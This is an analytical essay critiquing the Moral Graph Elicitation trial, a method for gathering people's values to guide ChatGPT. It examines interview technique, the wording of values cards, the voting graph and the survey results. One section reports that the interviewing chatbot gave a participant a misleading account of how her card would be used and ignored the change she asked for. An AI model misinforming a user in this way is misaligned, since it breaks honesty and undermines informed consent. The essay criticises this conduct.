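Answers about past choices are often inaccurate. Stephane Hess and David Hensher, in *Using conditioning on observed choices to retrieve individual-specific attribute processing strategies* (2010), studied Australian drivers who chose between routes with different travel times and costs. Some drivers who said they had ignored an attribute seemed only to have given it less weight. "I ignored the toll" may therefore mean "the toll didn't matter much to me". Similarly, a factor that a respondent leaves out of her account of a past decision may still have influenced it.

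A recent study of food choices seems much more discouraging. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes and then rank the attributes. The top of the ranking matched what the person's choices implied for only 12.9 percent of them. But 27 choices are too few to estimate well how much weight one person gives each attribute. Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because they found in simulations that they needed that many. Some of Farber's mismatches therefore probably come from errors in estimating the weights, not from errors in people's rankings.

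### Defending the opposite opinion

People can also explain choices they never made. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg showed this for moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with twelve statements on a nine-point scale, using a paper survey on a clipboard. The statements were about either general moral principles or current disputes, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic.

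The researchers had rigged the clipboard to reverse two of the statements. When participants turned the page over, a patch of glue on the back lifted off part of the survey and exposed versions with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed the same, so a person who had agreed that governments should not monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that they should. The researchers then asked participants to read some of the statements aloud and explain their answers.

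In all, 69 percent accepted at least one of the two reversed statements as their own, and 53 percent argued clearly for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. The second group gave reasons for the new position, so they hadn't just missed a change of wording.

The study does not show that people have no moral convictions. Some participants may have noticed something odd and assumed that they had misread the statement. Ticking a box about a principle also commits a person to much less than acting on it does. But the study gives good reason not to treat a fluent defence of a position as proof that the speaker holds it. People can argue for an opinion they rejected a few minutes earlier, so they can also argue for a slogan they learned only recently.

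An earlier experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues suggests that asking about an actual choice doesn't solve this problem, even when the choice is specific and only seconds old. In 2005 they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which of the two was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some gave reasons that fitted only the wrong photograph, such as liking earrings when the woman they had picked wore none.

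### Three kinds of error

People may describe a past choice inaccurately because they never noticed an influence on it, misremember it, or make the story neater than what happened. Asking about a recent, specific choice mainly reduces memory errors.

It barely helps with influences that people never noticed. The stocking shoppers were explaining a choice they had just made, with the stockings still in front of them. No interview technique can recover something that was never in a person's mind, so researchers can find such influences only by comparing many choices or by running an experiment, as Latané and Darley did. Interviewers should therefore treat respondents' accounts of what they paid attention to as reports of what they noticed, not as full explanations of why they acted.

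Asking about recent events helps most with errors of memory, especially if the interviewer asks about details. People remember their former opinions badly. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell asked students to write essays against their own views, which changed some of the students' opinions. The researchers then asked what the students had thought a week earlier. Those who had changed their minds reported their new opinion as the old one, while the control group remembered correctly. A woman who has changed her mind about abortion might remember holding her present view when she made a decision in her twenties, but she is more likely to be right about who was in the room and what she did next.

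Klein and MacGregor usually looked for incidents from the previous three months, though they thought officers remembered vivid ones well even after a year or more. They point out that the officers had thought about and discussed these incidents in the meantime. This may have helped the officers remember, but they could also have embellished the story each time they told it.

Asking about a specific event somewhat limits how much people can tidy up their motives, since an invented motive has to fit what happened. The father who shouted at his son can't easily claim to have been calm throughout. But in the photograph study, people explained even a choice made seconds earlier with reasons that couldn't have guided it. The wording of the questions probably matters more than how recent the choice was. An interviewer can ask what the person noticed, and in what order, before asking why any of it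 mattered. "It was just habit" should be an acceptable answer. It also helps to ask about the last occasion of a certain kind rather than ask for a good example.

Asking respondents to confirm a summary of what they said is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Klein and MacGregor report that nearly all their interviewees were pleased with the accuracy of the written accounts, but many of Hall's participants accepted a false record of their own opinions.

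Interviewers who ask about values have trouble finding choices that are both recent and important. Most people's latest decision was about something minor like lunch, and the decisions that tested their values may be ten years old. One compromise is to ask about the last time they helped someone else with a hard decision, which is likely to be more recent than their own hardest decision but still important.

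## An interview that moves from a slogan to a personal value

In MGE's interview, the participant first says how ChatGPT should answer a stranger's question. Another chatbot then asks about choices the participant has made. Klingefjord and colleagues built this chatbot in 2023 by giving instructions to GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. The chatbot keeps asking questions until it can describe what the participant pays attention to when choosing. The description goes on a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to.

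### What people attend to when they choose

The interview draws on research into how people search through their options. People usually make a series of smaller decisions rather than comparing everything at once, and each time they keep or drop an option because of some criterion. An interviewer who learns what someone looked at while choosing therefore learns at least some of that person's criteria.

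Klingefjord and colleagues define four terms on this basis. The table uses invented examples about a woman deciding whether her forgetful father should move in with her.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attentional policy (4.1) | A criterion that a person pays attention to when making a choice | Whether there is a bedroom without stairs |
| Constitutive attentional policy (4.2) | An attentional policy that is not merely instrumental, because the person considers attending to it part of living well | Tasks her father can still do for himself |
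| Value (4.3) | A set of constitutive attentional policies that a person often uses together in the same kind of choice | Those tasks, and moments when she is about to decide something for him |
| Meaningful choice (4.5) | A choice in which constitutive attentional policies play a major role | Whether he should move in |

"Policy" here means a habit of looking out for something, not a government policy. The woman cares about the bedroom only because her father needs somewhere safe to sleep. She watches for tasks he can still do because she thinks respecting him is part of being a good daughter, and she would want to do so even if it made the day harder.

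Under Taylor's formula, a single criterion could be a value, but Definition 4.3 requires a set, so that two people can compare their lists to find out whether they share a value. It also requires that the person "often" uses the criteria together, which a story about one event can't establish. The woman would have to describe other occasions, such as a doctor's appointment where she let her father answer the questions himself.

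The definition of a meaningful choice repeats Taylor's contrast between worth and taste. People see such a choice as reflecting on their character, and they can think of the options as noble or base as well as useful. Choosing a firm to move the father's furniture would rarely be a meaningful choice in this sense.

### Three kinds of honesty

To show what the format can distinguish, Klingefjord and colleagues present three cards that people might all call "honesty".

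| Card | Summary | What the person attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | Match claims to the evidence and be ready to change one's mind | Doubts due to the limits of one's methods; the line between fact and speculation |
| Honest Exchange | Notice how others could misread one's words, and invite their view | Precise phrasing; details that complete the picture; openings for the other person to contribute |
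| Embodied Authenticity | Speak and act in line with one's authentic self, even when it is hard | Bodily sensations of openness or constriction; chances to speak from the heart |

Suppose a friend asks a doctor whether a new diet pill is safe. If she chooses by Epistemic Humility, she tells him the trials lasted only six months. If she chooses by Honest Exchange, she asks what he means by "safe", since he may want to take the pill with his heart medicine. If she chooses by Embodied Authenticity, she might notice her stomach tighten as she starts to reassure him, and admit that she wouldn't take it herself. Her rating of how much she values honesty on a questionnaire would not show these differences.

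In a talk on his work with colleagues, Klingefjord told the audience to ignore the title and summary, which are generated and "not super important". He said the list of attentional policies makes it easy to see whether two people share a value.

It may be harder than that, because the doctor could use all three kinds of honesty in one conversation, and the card she got would depend on which moment she described. Some of the listed items also make odd criteria. For example, Embodied Authenticity includes a sense of settledness that arises when words and actions match one's truth. A person usually feels that after choosing, so it can guide the choice only if they can anticipate it.

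### Four ways past a slogan

Besides the questions about abortion and the boy who wouldn't do his homework, trial participants could pick a request to describe the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

People aren't used to describing their values as attentional policies, so Klingefjord and colleagues gave the chatbot four strategies, which it can combine. The invented questions below show how the chatbot might use each strategy after someone says "Abortion is murder".

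| Strategy | When the chatbot uses it | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Similar choices | Usually first | When you have had to protect someone, what did you pay attention to? |
| Underlying good | After a slogan or a rule | What good thing would this rule make possible? |
| The user's history | When the participant can't answer | Can you tell me about a time when you lived by this? |
| Role models | When the participant has no story | Whom do you admire for living this way, and what would they notice? |

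The question about an underlying good works much like laddering, so a participant can answer it with another political statement. That is harder to do with the question about personal history, which is related to the critical incident technique.

Answers about role models fit the definitions worst. If a man says that his grandmother always noticed who hadn't spoken at dinner, he has described a criterion that guided her choices, or that he remembers guiding them. He probably admires her for it, and Taylor would take that admiration seriously, but it doesn't show that he has ever done the same.

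The chatbot asks people about their own lives, but the card has to guide an adviser. The three honesty cards are written in the first person, whereas the cards from the trial are instructions that begin "ChatGPT should". Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a language model may differ from those for a human, for example in therapy. People also consider different things when they advise others than when they choose for themselves. For example, a nun may live by a vow of poverty but never suggest it to a friend who asks for help with her budget.

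### From answers to a card

Once the chatbot has found some attentional policies, it is instructed to "sanity check" that they are constitutive. It might ask the woman with the forgetful father whether she would still let him do things for himself if doing so did nothing for his health. Klingefjord and colleagues explain the check in one sentence, and the chatbot's exact instructions are in the project's published code. About 97 percent of participants reached a card.

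A separate prompt tells the model to write the card, and the participant can ask for changes until satisfied. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, which set out the design in August 2023, gives another reason for having a language model write the card. The model's wording makes it easier for "people from different ideologies to embrace the same card". This aim can conflict with accuracy, because a more appealing description of a conviction may be less faithful to it.

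Many participants describe similar values, so the software tries to merge duplicates. It keeps a shared pool of cards. When an interview produces a new card, the participant doesn't see it straight away. The software first converts its attentional policies into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and looks for neighbours in the pool. A language model then decides whether any neighbour is the same value. Four conditions must all hold:

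- People following either card would pay attention to exactly the same things.
- Someone who articulated one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
- The cards are about equally detailed.
- The people behind the cards would regard any remaining difference as an oversight and agree to correct it on both.

If the model finds a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it represents them. Otherwise the new card joins the pool. The trial ended with 85 distinct values.

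These conditions are stricter than the August 2023 design, under which two cards could count as identical if they "would lead to the same choices in the same situation". That rule could have merged the values of two sellers who both mention a car's faulty brakes, one out of concern for the buyer and the other because he believes in keeping a clear conscience, even though a survey of values is meant to distinguish them.

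Still, for two of the four conditions, the language model has to predict how people would react to a card. When Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants afterwards, 95 percent felt their merged value represented them well. That is reassuring, but people can accept a text they wouldn't have written, as Hall's participants did.

### From "murder" to "Religious Adherence"

Klingefjord and colleagues reproduce one full interview in Appendix D.1. The participant is the woman who told the girl not to have the abortion and warned her, "You would be committing murder".

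The chatbot replied that she seemed to see life as sacred and to believe in following religious teachings. It then asked for a personal story about a decision based on these values, without first asking about similar choices. She answered by arguing that God says "Thou shalt not kill" and never exempted babies from this law, even though people in ancient times had ways to abort them.

The chatbot tried again, asking about a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her and what she had paid attention to. This time she recalled once thinking she was pregnant. Although she was a Christian at the time, she said she "would have gotten an abortion" because she was in college and more concerned about herself.

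The chatbot next asked what she pays attention to when she thinks about that time. She said she notices how much has changed, since she has matured in her faith and no longer considers herself pro-choice. The chatbot then asked which feelings or thoughts stand out when she reflects on it. She wrote that she thinks of how others would feel and doesn't just focus on herself. She also remembered how scared and worried she had been, and that she "did not fully consider the full outcome" of her actions.

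The chatbot listed these points back to her and asked whether they opened up new possibilities and helped her towards the right path. She said they would if she remembered to look to the Bible, and that it tells Christians what to do in just about any circumstance. Finally, the chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She said yes to both and repeated the chatbot's wording almost exactly.

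It then showed her a card called "Religious Adherence", with the summary "ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs." The table compares the card's four items with what she had said.

| Item on the card | Closest match in her answers |
|---|---|
| Situations where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions | She looks to the Bible when she doesn't know what to do |
| Feelings of loyalty and blessing when following religious principles | None |
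| Actions that fit the user's religious beliefs | "Do what Jesus would want you to do" |
| Consequences of not following those beliefs | She had not fully considered the outcome of her actions |

### How well the card fits her answers

"Religious Adherence" is a reasonable two-word title for what mattered to her. She mentioned Jesus, God or the Bible in most of her answers, and she connected her change of mind about abortion with her growth as a Christian.

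The list is much less convincing, although Klingefjord considers it the important part. Its most vivid item is the feelings of loyalty and blessing, neither of which the interviewee mentioned. The card leaves out the fear and worry she did mention, and even the Bible. It also omits her concern for how others would feel, which was the clearest thing she said about what she attends to.

GPT-4 may have added loyalty and blessing because it associates them with what religious people feel. They may also have come from another participant, because the merging procedure shows people an existing card when it finds a match, and we can't tell from the transcript whether that happened here. Either way, the description of attention she was looking at hadn't come from her.

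Her story was also a poor basis for a card. By her account, she only thought she was pregnant, so she was describing an abortion she expected to choose, not one she had. The chatbot had asked for a decision in which her faith guided her, but she described one guided instead by her situation at college and her concern for herself. Taken literally, Definition 4.1 would put those on her list of attentional policies.

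Her story had some use, because people can learn what they value from a choice they regret. She now judges her younger self by a standard, which Taylor calls strong evaluation. But the chatbot never asked when she had acted on this standard. It asked what she pays attention to when she thinks about that time, which is a question about remembering rather than choosing. She had said that she failed to consider the full outcome of her actions, but the chatbot then described the opposite as her habit, telling her that she reflects on the full outcomes of her decisions when she makes them.

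The chatbot also never clearly checked whether anything was constitutive. Its question about confidence came close to treating the Bible as a means to feeling sure of herself. It would have done better to ask whether she would still want to consult the Bible if doing so left her less confident. According to *Our Tech*, an undated description of the chatbot by its developers, the system double-checks that it isn't "incepting values in people's minds". The only visible check in this interview came at the end, when the chatbot asked her whether the finished card was accurate.

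A card based on her most specific answers might have looked like this invented one, called "Looking past my fear":

- fear that keeps me thinking only about myself
- people my decision will affect, and how they would feel
- outcomes I haven't let myself consider
- passages in the Bible that speak to the situation

She might have rejected this card, and like the real one, it leaves out her belief that abortion is murder. But it would give ChatGPT much more guidance on how to help a frightened girl. "Actions that align with the user's religious beliefs" leaves the model to decide which actions those are. In the discussion under the LessWrong post *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, a commenter argued that the choice of format mainly determines where human deliberation stops and the language model's common sense takes over. With a card as general as "Religious Adherence", the model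 has to rely mostly on its common sense.

### "Only with fellow Christians"

When the chatbot asked whether the card was accurate, the participant wrote, "Yes exactly", but added that it should apply only if the person is a Christian. She believed that other religions are false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their religion would violate her own faith.

The chatbot had invited changes, and it could easily have made this one by replacing "the user" with "a Christian user". Instead it told her that the card was specific to her personal values and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", and that ChatGPT would respect the beliefs of people of other religions. She said no, she could not encourage others to follow a false god. The chatbot then said the process was about how her values might guide ChatGPT's interactions with her specifically, and asked whether the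 card was accurate for those interactions alone. "Yes but only with fellow Christians," she replied. The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value and left the card unchanged.

It gave her a misleading account of how her card would be used. The Meaning Alignment Institute ran the trial as a step towards "one fine-tuned model" for people of every political group and culture, not a personal version of ChatGPT for each participant. Her card went into a branch about religion in the shared moral graph, where other participants judged a different value, "Faith-anchored personal growth", to be wiser. Under that value, ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and their conscience.

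On one reading, the chatbot was partly right. The moral graph ties each comparison between values to a context, so a card about religion need not affect how ChatGPT answers an atheist who asks about tax. But it could still affect how ChatGPT answers a Muslim who asks about prayer, which is what she objected to.

Perhaps a guide for everyone shouldn't include her condition, since a chatbot that helped only Christians keep their faith would treat other believers unfairly. But her condition isn't ideological under Definition 4.4, because she was making a claim about God, not defending a social order. So the chatbot had no reason to treat it as a slogan and ask what value lay behind it. It could have explained that the card would apply to people of all religions and let her reword or withdraw her condition. Without that explanation, her final "yes" can't count as agreement to the card that entered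 the graph.

### Whether such values are harder to fake

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values in this format are "somewhat more difficult to fabricate" because people learn what to pay attention to by acting on a value regularly. A rousing speech or pressure from friends can more easily get people to repeat a phrase than to describe what someone who lives by it would notice. The Meaning Alignment Institute likewise thinks a marketing slogan is unlikely to end up in the moral graph, because the chatbot keeps asking participants what they care about more deeply.

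When asked about compassion, a volunteer who has spent years visiting people in hospital might say that she always sits down, because patients stop talking when a visitor looks ready to leave. A candidate who puts "compassion" on his posters may not be able to give that kind of detail.

But the argument would be stronger if participants wrote their own lists. In MGE, a language model writes them, and it can produce a plausible list for compassion whether or not the participant has ever visited anyone. The participant then only has to recognise the list as good. The card "Religious Adherence", for example, includes loyalty and blessing, which the participant never supplied. People who have lived by a value for decades may also have trouble naming the cues they use, like Klein and MacGregor's fire commanders, so a poor list may not mean that someone lacks the value.

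For these reasons, the transcript is better evidence than the card. Researchers could test this by interviewing people about one value they live by and one they only admire, then asking readers to guess which is which, once from the participants' own answers and once from the finished cards. Klingefjord and colleagues report no such test. They also limit their claim to well-meaning participants and leave defences against deliberate deception to later work.

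### An ideology and the reasons for holding it

In Appendix A.2, Klingefjord and colleagues separate an ideology from a person's motives for adopting it. They say only that one can distinguish a person's stance from the values that led to it, "if they exist", because the motives may be peer pressure rather than a value.

In a footnote to its first account of the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute concedes that there isn't always a value beneath a rule. In such cases, it says, the chatbot "tends to find something else that really matters to the user". Edelman and colleagues' description of MGE as "filtering out ideological slogans to reveal underlying criteria" can obscure this, because it suggests that the criteria were there all along.

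That may be a good result for a project that collects values, because the value the interview finds can be genuine, but it doesn't reliably show what lies behind a slogan. If a man repeats "Abortion is murder" because everyone at his church does, and the chatbot finds that he cares about listening to his daughters, his card records a real value that doesn't explain his view on abortion. Nothing on the card distinguishes him from someone whose value does explain it. The chatbot could easily ask at the end whether the card describes why the participant gave the first answer.

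The institute makes its most ambitious claim about what it calls "bad values", such as "white supremacy" and "making the suckers pay", which it says aren't values under its definition. The interview is supposed to find a motive that other people can relate to, such as "protecting my community" or "taking agency over my situation", which the participant then agrees is what they really care about.

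A white supremacist and a volunteer firefighter may both sincerely want to protect their communities, but they pay attention to different things. The supremacist might watch who is moving into the street, while the firefighter checks which elderly neighbours are alone in a storm. Attentional policies are well suited to recording that difference, and the rules for merging cards should then keep the two cards separate. But this works only if the chatbot writes down what the supremacist actually looks for, and most people could then no longer relate to his card.

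## What the trial with 500 Americans found

One transcript can show how MGE's interview goes wrong, but not how often. In the 2023 trial, which OpenAI funded, Klingefjord and colleagues took 500 people through the whole procedure and then asked them about the experience. Most were pleased, but the trial gives much better evidence that participants were satisfied than that their cards were accurate.

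### Who took part

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to join online studies, and matched the sample to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. They did not match it by religion, which matters a great deal when the question comes from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

Participants also chose which of the three questions to answer: the girl's about abortion, the parent's about a boy's homework, or the one about weapons at the Capitol riot. So even if the 500 resembled the country, the people who answered the abortion question may not have. Someone with strong opinions about abortion could have picked it for that reason, or picked the homework question to avoid an argument.

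The median time of 15 minutes is short compared with Bruce's interviews or the two hours that Klein and MacGregor spent on a single fire. MGE also uses only about 35,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) per participant. The short sessions and low token use make large samples affordable, but 15 minutes gives people little time to remember a decision in any detail.

### Stories about becoming wiser

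After the interview, each participant read three short stories written by GPT-4. In each story, a person who used to choose by one value in some context, such as advising someone in distress, now chooses by another. Participants said whether the person had become wiser, rather than which value they themselves preferred.

Klingefjord and colleagues take their definition of "wiser" from Taylor and the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a given context, a person considers value A wiser than value B if, once they learn to choose by A, they no longer need B. This may be because A clarifies what was important about B, or because A balances it with other important values.

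In their main example, a story from the parenting question, a parent moves from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" after realising that discipline was meant to give the child a sense of achievement and that curiosity does this better. Participants agreed that this was a gain in wisdom. They did not rank "Igniting Curiosity" against a value about a healthy family environment. The researchers call that move a "shift in focus", because the parent would be pursuing a different good rather than finding a better way to achieve the same one.

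The researchers count someone as wiser only if that person no longer needs their old value. But a father who has learned to spark his son's curiosity may still need discipline when the boy has to brush his teeth, so a participant could think the father had become wiser without believing that he no longer needed his old value. The researchers acknowledge that the way they wrote the stories makes participants more likely to understand "wiser" as they do, but doesn't guarantee it.

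The software first groups values that could be wiser or less wise versions of each other. It then has GPT-4 work out what the two values have in common, what the person came to understand, and how their attention changed. Participants see the three stories closest to their own value. Because the stories give reasons for the change they describe, they could sway the vote.

### Eighty-five values and a hundred links

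The votes produce the moral graph, in which each point is a value and each link points from a less wise value to a wiser one in a particular context. The trial's graph has 85 values and 100 links.

According to the paper, a link needs a majority of participants to agree. The Meaning Alignment Institute described a stricter rule in October 2023. It dropped a link if a substantial minority thought the arrow should point the other way, or if answers were spread too widely over the four possible responses (wiser, less wise, a separate concern, or unsure). Only 71 possible links had enough votes to consider, and the institute dropped two because people disagreed about the direction. That would leave at most 69, not 100. The researchers may have lowered the number of votes they required before they wrote the paper, but neither account explains the difference.

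Few people voted on each link. If 500 participants judged three stories each, they cast about 1,500 votes, or at most 15 per link on average. When the public is evenly split on whether a change is a gain in wisdom, a sample of 15 will still have a majority in favour half the time. The stricter rule would remove some of these accidental links, but any single link still deserves little weight.

The researchers also call the graph coherent because it contained only one small cycle. In a cycle, for example, B is wiser than A, C is wiser than B, and A is wiser than C. Finding only one is weak evidence that people share an ordering of values, because a graph this sparse offers few chances for cycles. If the 100 links join different pairs of values, the graph must contain at least 16 independent loops, ignoring the direction of the arrows. If a coin toss decided each direction, a loop of three values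 would become a cycle one time in four, and a loop of five one time in sixteen. Sixteen loops would then produce about four cycles if they all had three values, and about one if they all had five.

The researchers found the winning values with PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders invented to rank web pages. A page ranks high if other high-ranking pages link to it, and a value ranks high if participants judge it wiser than other high-ranking values. Suppose one participant says that A is wiser than B, and another says that C is wiser than A. C then gets some credit from the first vote too, although the first participant never compared C with anything.

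The researchers hoped that this would bring out the values of people with relevant experience. A language model found 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These produced 20 values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22 percent of the conversations, or about 13. As the researchers added more participants' votes, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple vote count.

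In the abstract, Klingefjord and colleagues write that the process "often" brings such expert values to the top, but they plot the rise of only one, "Informed Autonomy". The woman whose card became "Religious Adherence" had once expected to have an abortion, so she probably counts as an expert by the same standard, but her value lost to "Faith-anchored personal growth". To show that PageRank favours values that come from experience, the researchers would need to track all 20 values and compare them with values from people who had never faced the decision.

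### What participants said afterwards

Most of the trial's main results come from the survey at the end. For the comparison with Polis, the researchers counted a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale as agreement.

| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Reached a values card | 97% |
| Felt well represented | 89.1% |
| Thought their value had a fair position in the graph | 89% |
| Gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
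| Said the process clarified their thinking | 71% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

The first figure, 97 percent, is a completion rate. It shows that ordinary people can complete the interview, even when they start with a slogan, which was far from certain beforehand. The completion rate doesn't show that the cards are accurate, since it also includes the woman in the transcript.

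To find out whether people felt represented, the researchers asked, "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" This question combines the values participants submitted with those they voted for, so a participant with a mediocre card could answer yes because she liked the other people's values she had just voted for.

Participants also answered the survey right after the task, when they had already approved their cards and a polite chatbot had thanked them, so they had little reason to object. The Meaning Alignment Institute goes further and writes that people endorsed the cards as representing what they care about "even more than their prior responses". None of the survey results it lists compares the cards with those earlier responses.

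Asking the same people again later would be a better test. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. If MGE's participants still recognised their own cards two weeks later, when mixed with similar cards from strangers, their endorsement would be much stronger evidence.

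Researchers can also check consistency within a single session. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) describes a study that asked 1,789 American adults to choose between pairs of values for an AI system, such as honesty and helpfulness. Everyone saw each pair twice, with the order reversed. After exclusions, participants made the same choice both times in about 79 percent of cases. They took longer on the pairs where they switched, which suggests they were torn rather than careless. MGE's votes had no comparable check, so nobody knows how many would change if the options were presented differently.

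The researchers also tested whether values from one question apply to another. They showed each participant six values, some from the question that person had chosen and some from the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply. Participants picked values from their own question 38.2 percent of the time and values from the other two 38.3 percent.

Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise. But the software had picked the six values for their similarity to the participant's own, so the values it showed from other questions were the ones most likely to fit. The result might also mean that many cards are too general. If a card written for a question about rioters' weapons fits a question about a pregnant girl equally well, it may contain little that is specific to either.

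### Fierce first messages and satisfied participants

Participants felt about equally well represented whether their first messages were scored as not ideological, slightly ideological or very ideological. The researchers report no correlation between ideology scores and how well represented people felt, even though the chatbot kept steering those who began with slogans away from what they had said.

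This is a welcome result, since a procedure that alienated everyone with strong opinions would be useless for politics. But high overall satisfaction makes a correlation with ideology hard to detect. Suppose that 50 of the 500 participants were very ideological, and that 80 percent of them felt represented, compared with 90 percent of the rest. The ideological group would be twice as likely to be dissatisfied, yet with so few people in it, the difference can fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also report no human check of the scores, and any errors in them would make a real difference even harder to detect.

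The researchers present this finding as evidence that MGE is robust, by which they mean that a resourceful third party would find its output hard to influence. Participants' satisfaction has little to do with that. A man might well have been satisfied if the interview had replaced his slogan with his real value, but he would also have been satisfied if he had slipped the slogan past the chatbot and onto a card.

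The trial would have been more informative if the researchers had scored the finished cards with the same prompt and compared them with the first messages. They report one example of a change from first message to finished card, the interview with the woman who wrote about murder, and give no figures for the other 499 participants.

The researchers could also have tested the effect of a slogan campaign directly. They could have shown half of a new sample a week of advertisements built around a phrase such as "Family Values", then checked whether that half produced different cards and links. MGE might well pass such a test, but neither the paper nor the institute's report describes one.

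Deliberate manipulation looks easy at this scale, and Klingefjord and colleagues don't claim that MGE can withstand it. If 6 of 15 people consider a change wise, four coordinated votes in favour would produce a majority of 10 out of 19. The software also gives people stories close to their own value, so a group that submitted the same value would tend to get the same stories to vote on.

### Republicans and Democrats

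The Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 report compared Republicans and Democrats. Both overwhelmingly endorsed the values they had submitted and voted for, Republicans even more strongly. Republicans were also more likely to say that the process had clarified what mattered to them, and more inclined to trust it to create a wise version of ChatGPT. Democrats gained more respect for other participants. Both groups thought their own contributions would probably affect the result.

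These results are evidence against the worry that a values interview run by an AI company's chatbot would suit liberals and put conservatives off. But they don't show that the chatbot recorded both groups' values equally well, since a conservative who expected a lecture may have given high marks just because the chatbot asked polite questions.

The institute writes in its summary that 75 percent of participants gained substantial respect "for those across the political divide", but by its own description, the survey asked about respect for other participants after seeing their values. Participants read values cards and stories about fictional people, and nothing in the published description suggests that they learned which party anyone supported. A Democrat who admired a card about mentors may have assumed that another Democrat wrote it.

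The institute also reports that Republicans and Democrats came to agree on values despite their different views on abortion. It searched the data for cases in which a Republican and a Democrat had backed different values but both had voted for a third value as wiser, and it found many. These cases show that people from different parties do sometimes agree, but two people can agree on something that divides their parties.

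Unlike Polis, MGE doesn't require support from both sides. The institute considers such a requirement unnecessary because it keeps only links on which few people disagree. That argument holds fairly well under its strict rule but not under the simple majority described in the paper, because 55 percent support in an evenly divided sample could come from 90 percent of one party and 20 percent of the other. The institute could settle this by reporting each link's support by party, though with about 15 votes per link the figures would be very rough.

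### Two comparisons with Polis

Satisfaction figures are hard to judge alone because people tend to be polite about almost any consultation they take part in. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore ran two control studies on Polis, each with 300 people from a sample like the main trial's.

| | First control | Second control |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" | How ChatGPT should respond to the girl considering an abortion |
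| Starting statements | 25 from Collective Constitutional AI | 25 first messages from MGE interviews |
| Purpose | Repeat the earlier consultation | Use the same topic as MGE |

MGE scored higher than Polis on every question the researchers considered relevant. Its participants were more likely to believe that their submission captured what they cared about, to trust the process, and to expect their contribution to end up in the right place.

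The first control differs from MGE in almost every way. MGE's participants answered a particular person's question, while the control group had to think of general rules for a chatbot, so some of MGE's lead could come from the difference in topic.

The second control is a better comparison because it keeps the topic fixed, but it uses what people wrote before the chatbot asked them anything. Some of those messages were the slogans and rules that the interview is designed to get past. A participant on Polis who had to vote on other people's slogans might well feel poorly represented.

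Even here, the two groups had very different experiences. In MGE, a chatbot spends several minutes asking each person about their life, then writes something flattering about what they value. On Polis, people vote on strangers' sentences, and some may never write one themselves. The controls give fairly good evidence that people like MGE more, but they can't show that values cards are the reason. Another control could have the same friendly chatbot summarise people's opinions without looking for values. If they felt just as well represented by the summary, the conversation would explain the preference for MGE, rather than the values cards.

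### Four readings of 89 percent

After the graph was finished, the researchers showed each participant their own value and two of its neighbours, one that other people had voted wiser and one they had voted less wise. 89 percent of participants agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. The researchers and their later co-authors have described this result in four ways.

| Source | What 89 percent are supposed to have accepted |
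|---|---|
| Klingefjord and colleagues, Section 5.6 | The position of their own value |
| Klingefjord and colleagues, abstract | The final moral graph, even if their value didn't win |
| Klingefjord and colleagues, Appendix A.4 | The winning value ahead of their own |
| Edelman and colleagues | Both the process and the output |

Section 5.6 describes the question participants were asked, so it is the best guide to what they agreed to. The abstract overstates their answer, because they judged where one value was placed relative to two others, not the whole graph of 85 values. Edelman and colleagues overstate it further by extending it to the process.

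The claim in the appendix is much stronger, because someone can consider a result fair without preferring the winner. A candidate who comes second in an honest election may accept the result and still believe she would make the better mayor. Likewise, a participant can think that her value belongs below another, given how people voted, and still live by her own.

The woman in the transcript, for example, had objected to encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in their religion, but the value that ranked above hers encourages them at least as much as her own card did. She might have called the ranking fair, but it's hard to believe she would have put the winning value ahead of her own belief. The paper doesn't report her answer to the question.

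In the appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues also conclude that most people who started with an ideological response were impressed by the winning value in their branch of the graph. But the 89 percent they cite covers participants in general, and they don't give a separate figure for this group. They use the same survey result to support the claim that wisdom votes can be chained together for at least one step, as PageRank requires. The survey question was about fairness, so the result doesn't establish that either.

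Most of MGE's participants could find their value on the graph and thought it was in a reasonable place. In an ordinary vote, people whose option loses often feel that their vote was wasted, so this would be an advantage if it remained true once the graph had consequences. The Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall at that point, because participants had not yet used a model trained on the graph.

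### What has followed

In 2023 the institute planned a second graph with 100 questions instead of three and participants from around the world, and estimated that recruiting them and running the models would cost $50,000. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they were training a model on a new, larger graph and would soon know whether users preferred it. They also said they did not yet know how well the interview works in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

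As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a larger moral graph built from human interviews, a replication outside the United States, or an independent test of MGE. The evidence that MGE works on people still comes from one trial, which MGE's designers ran and analysed.

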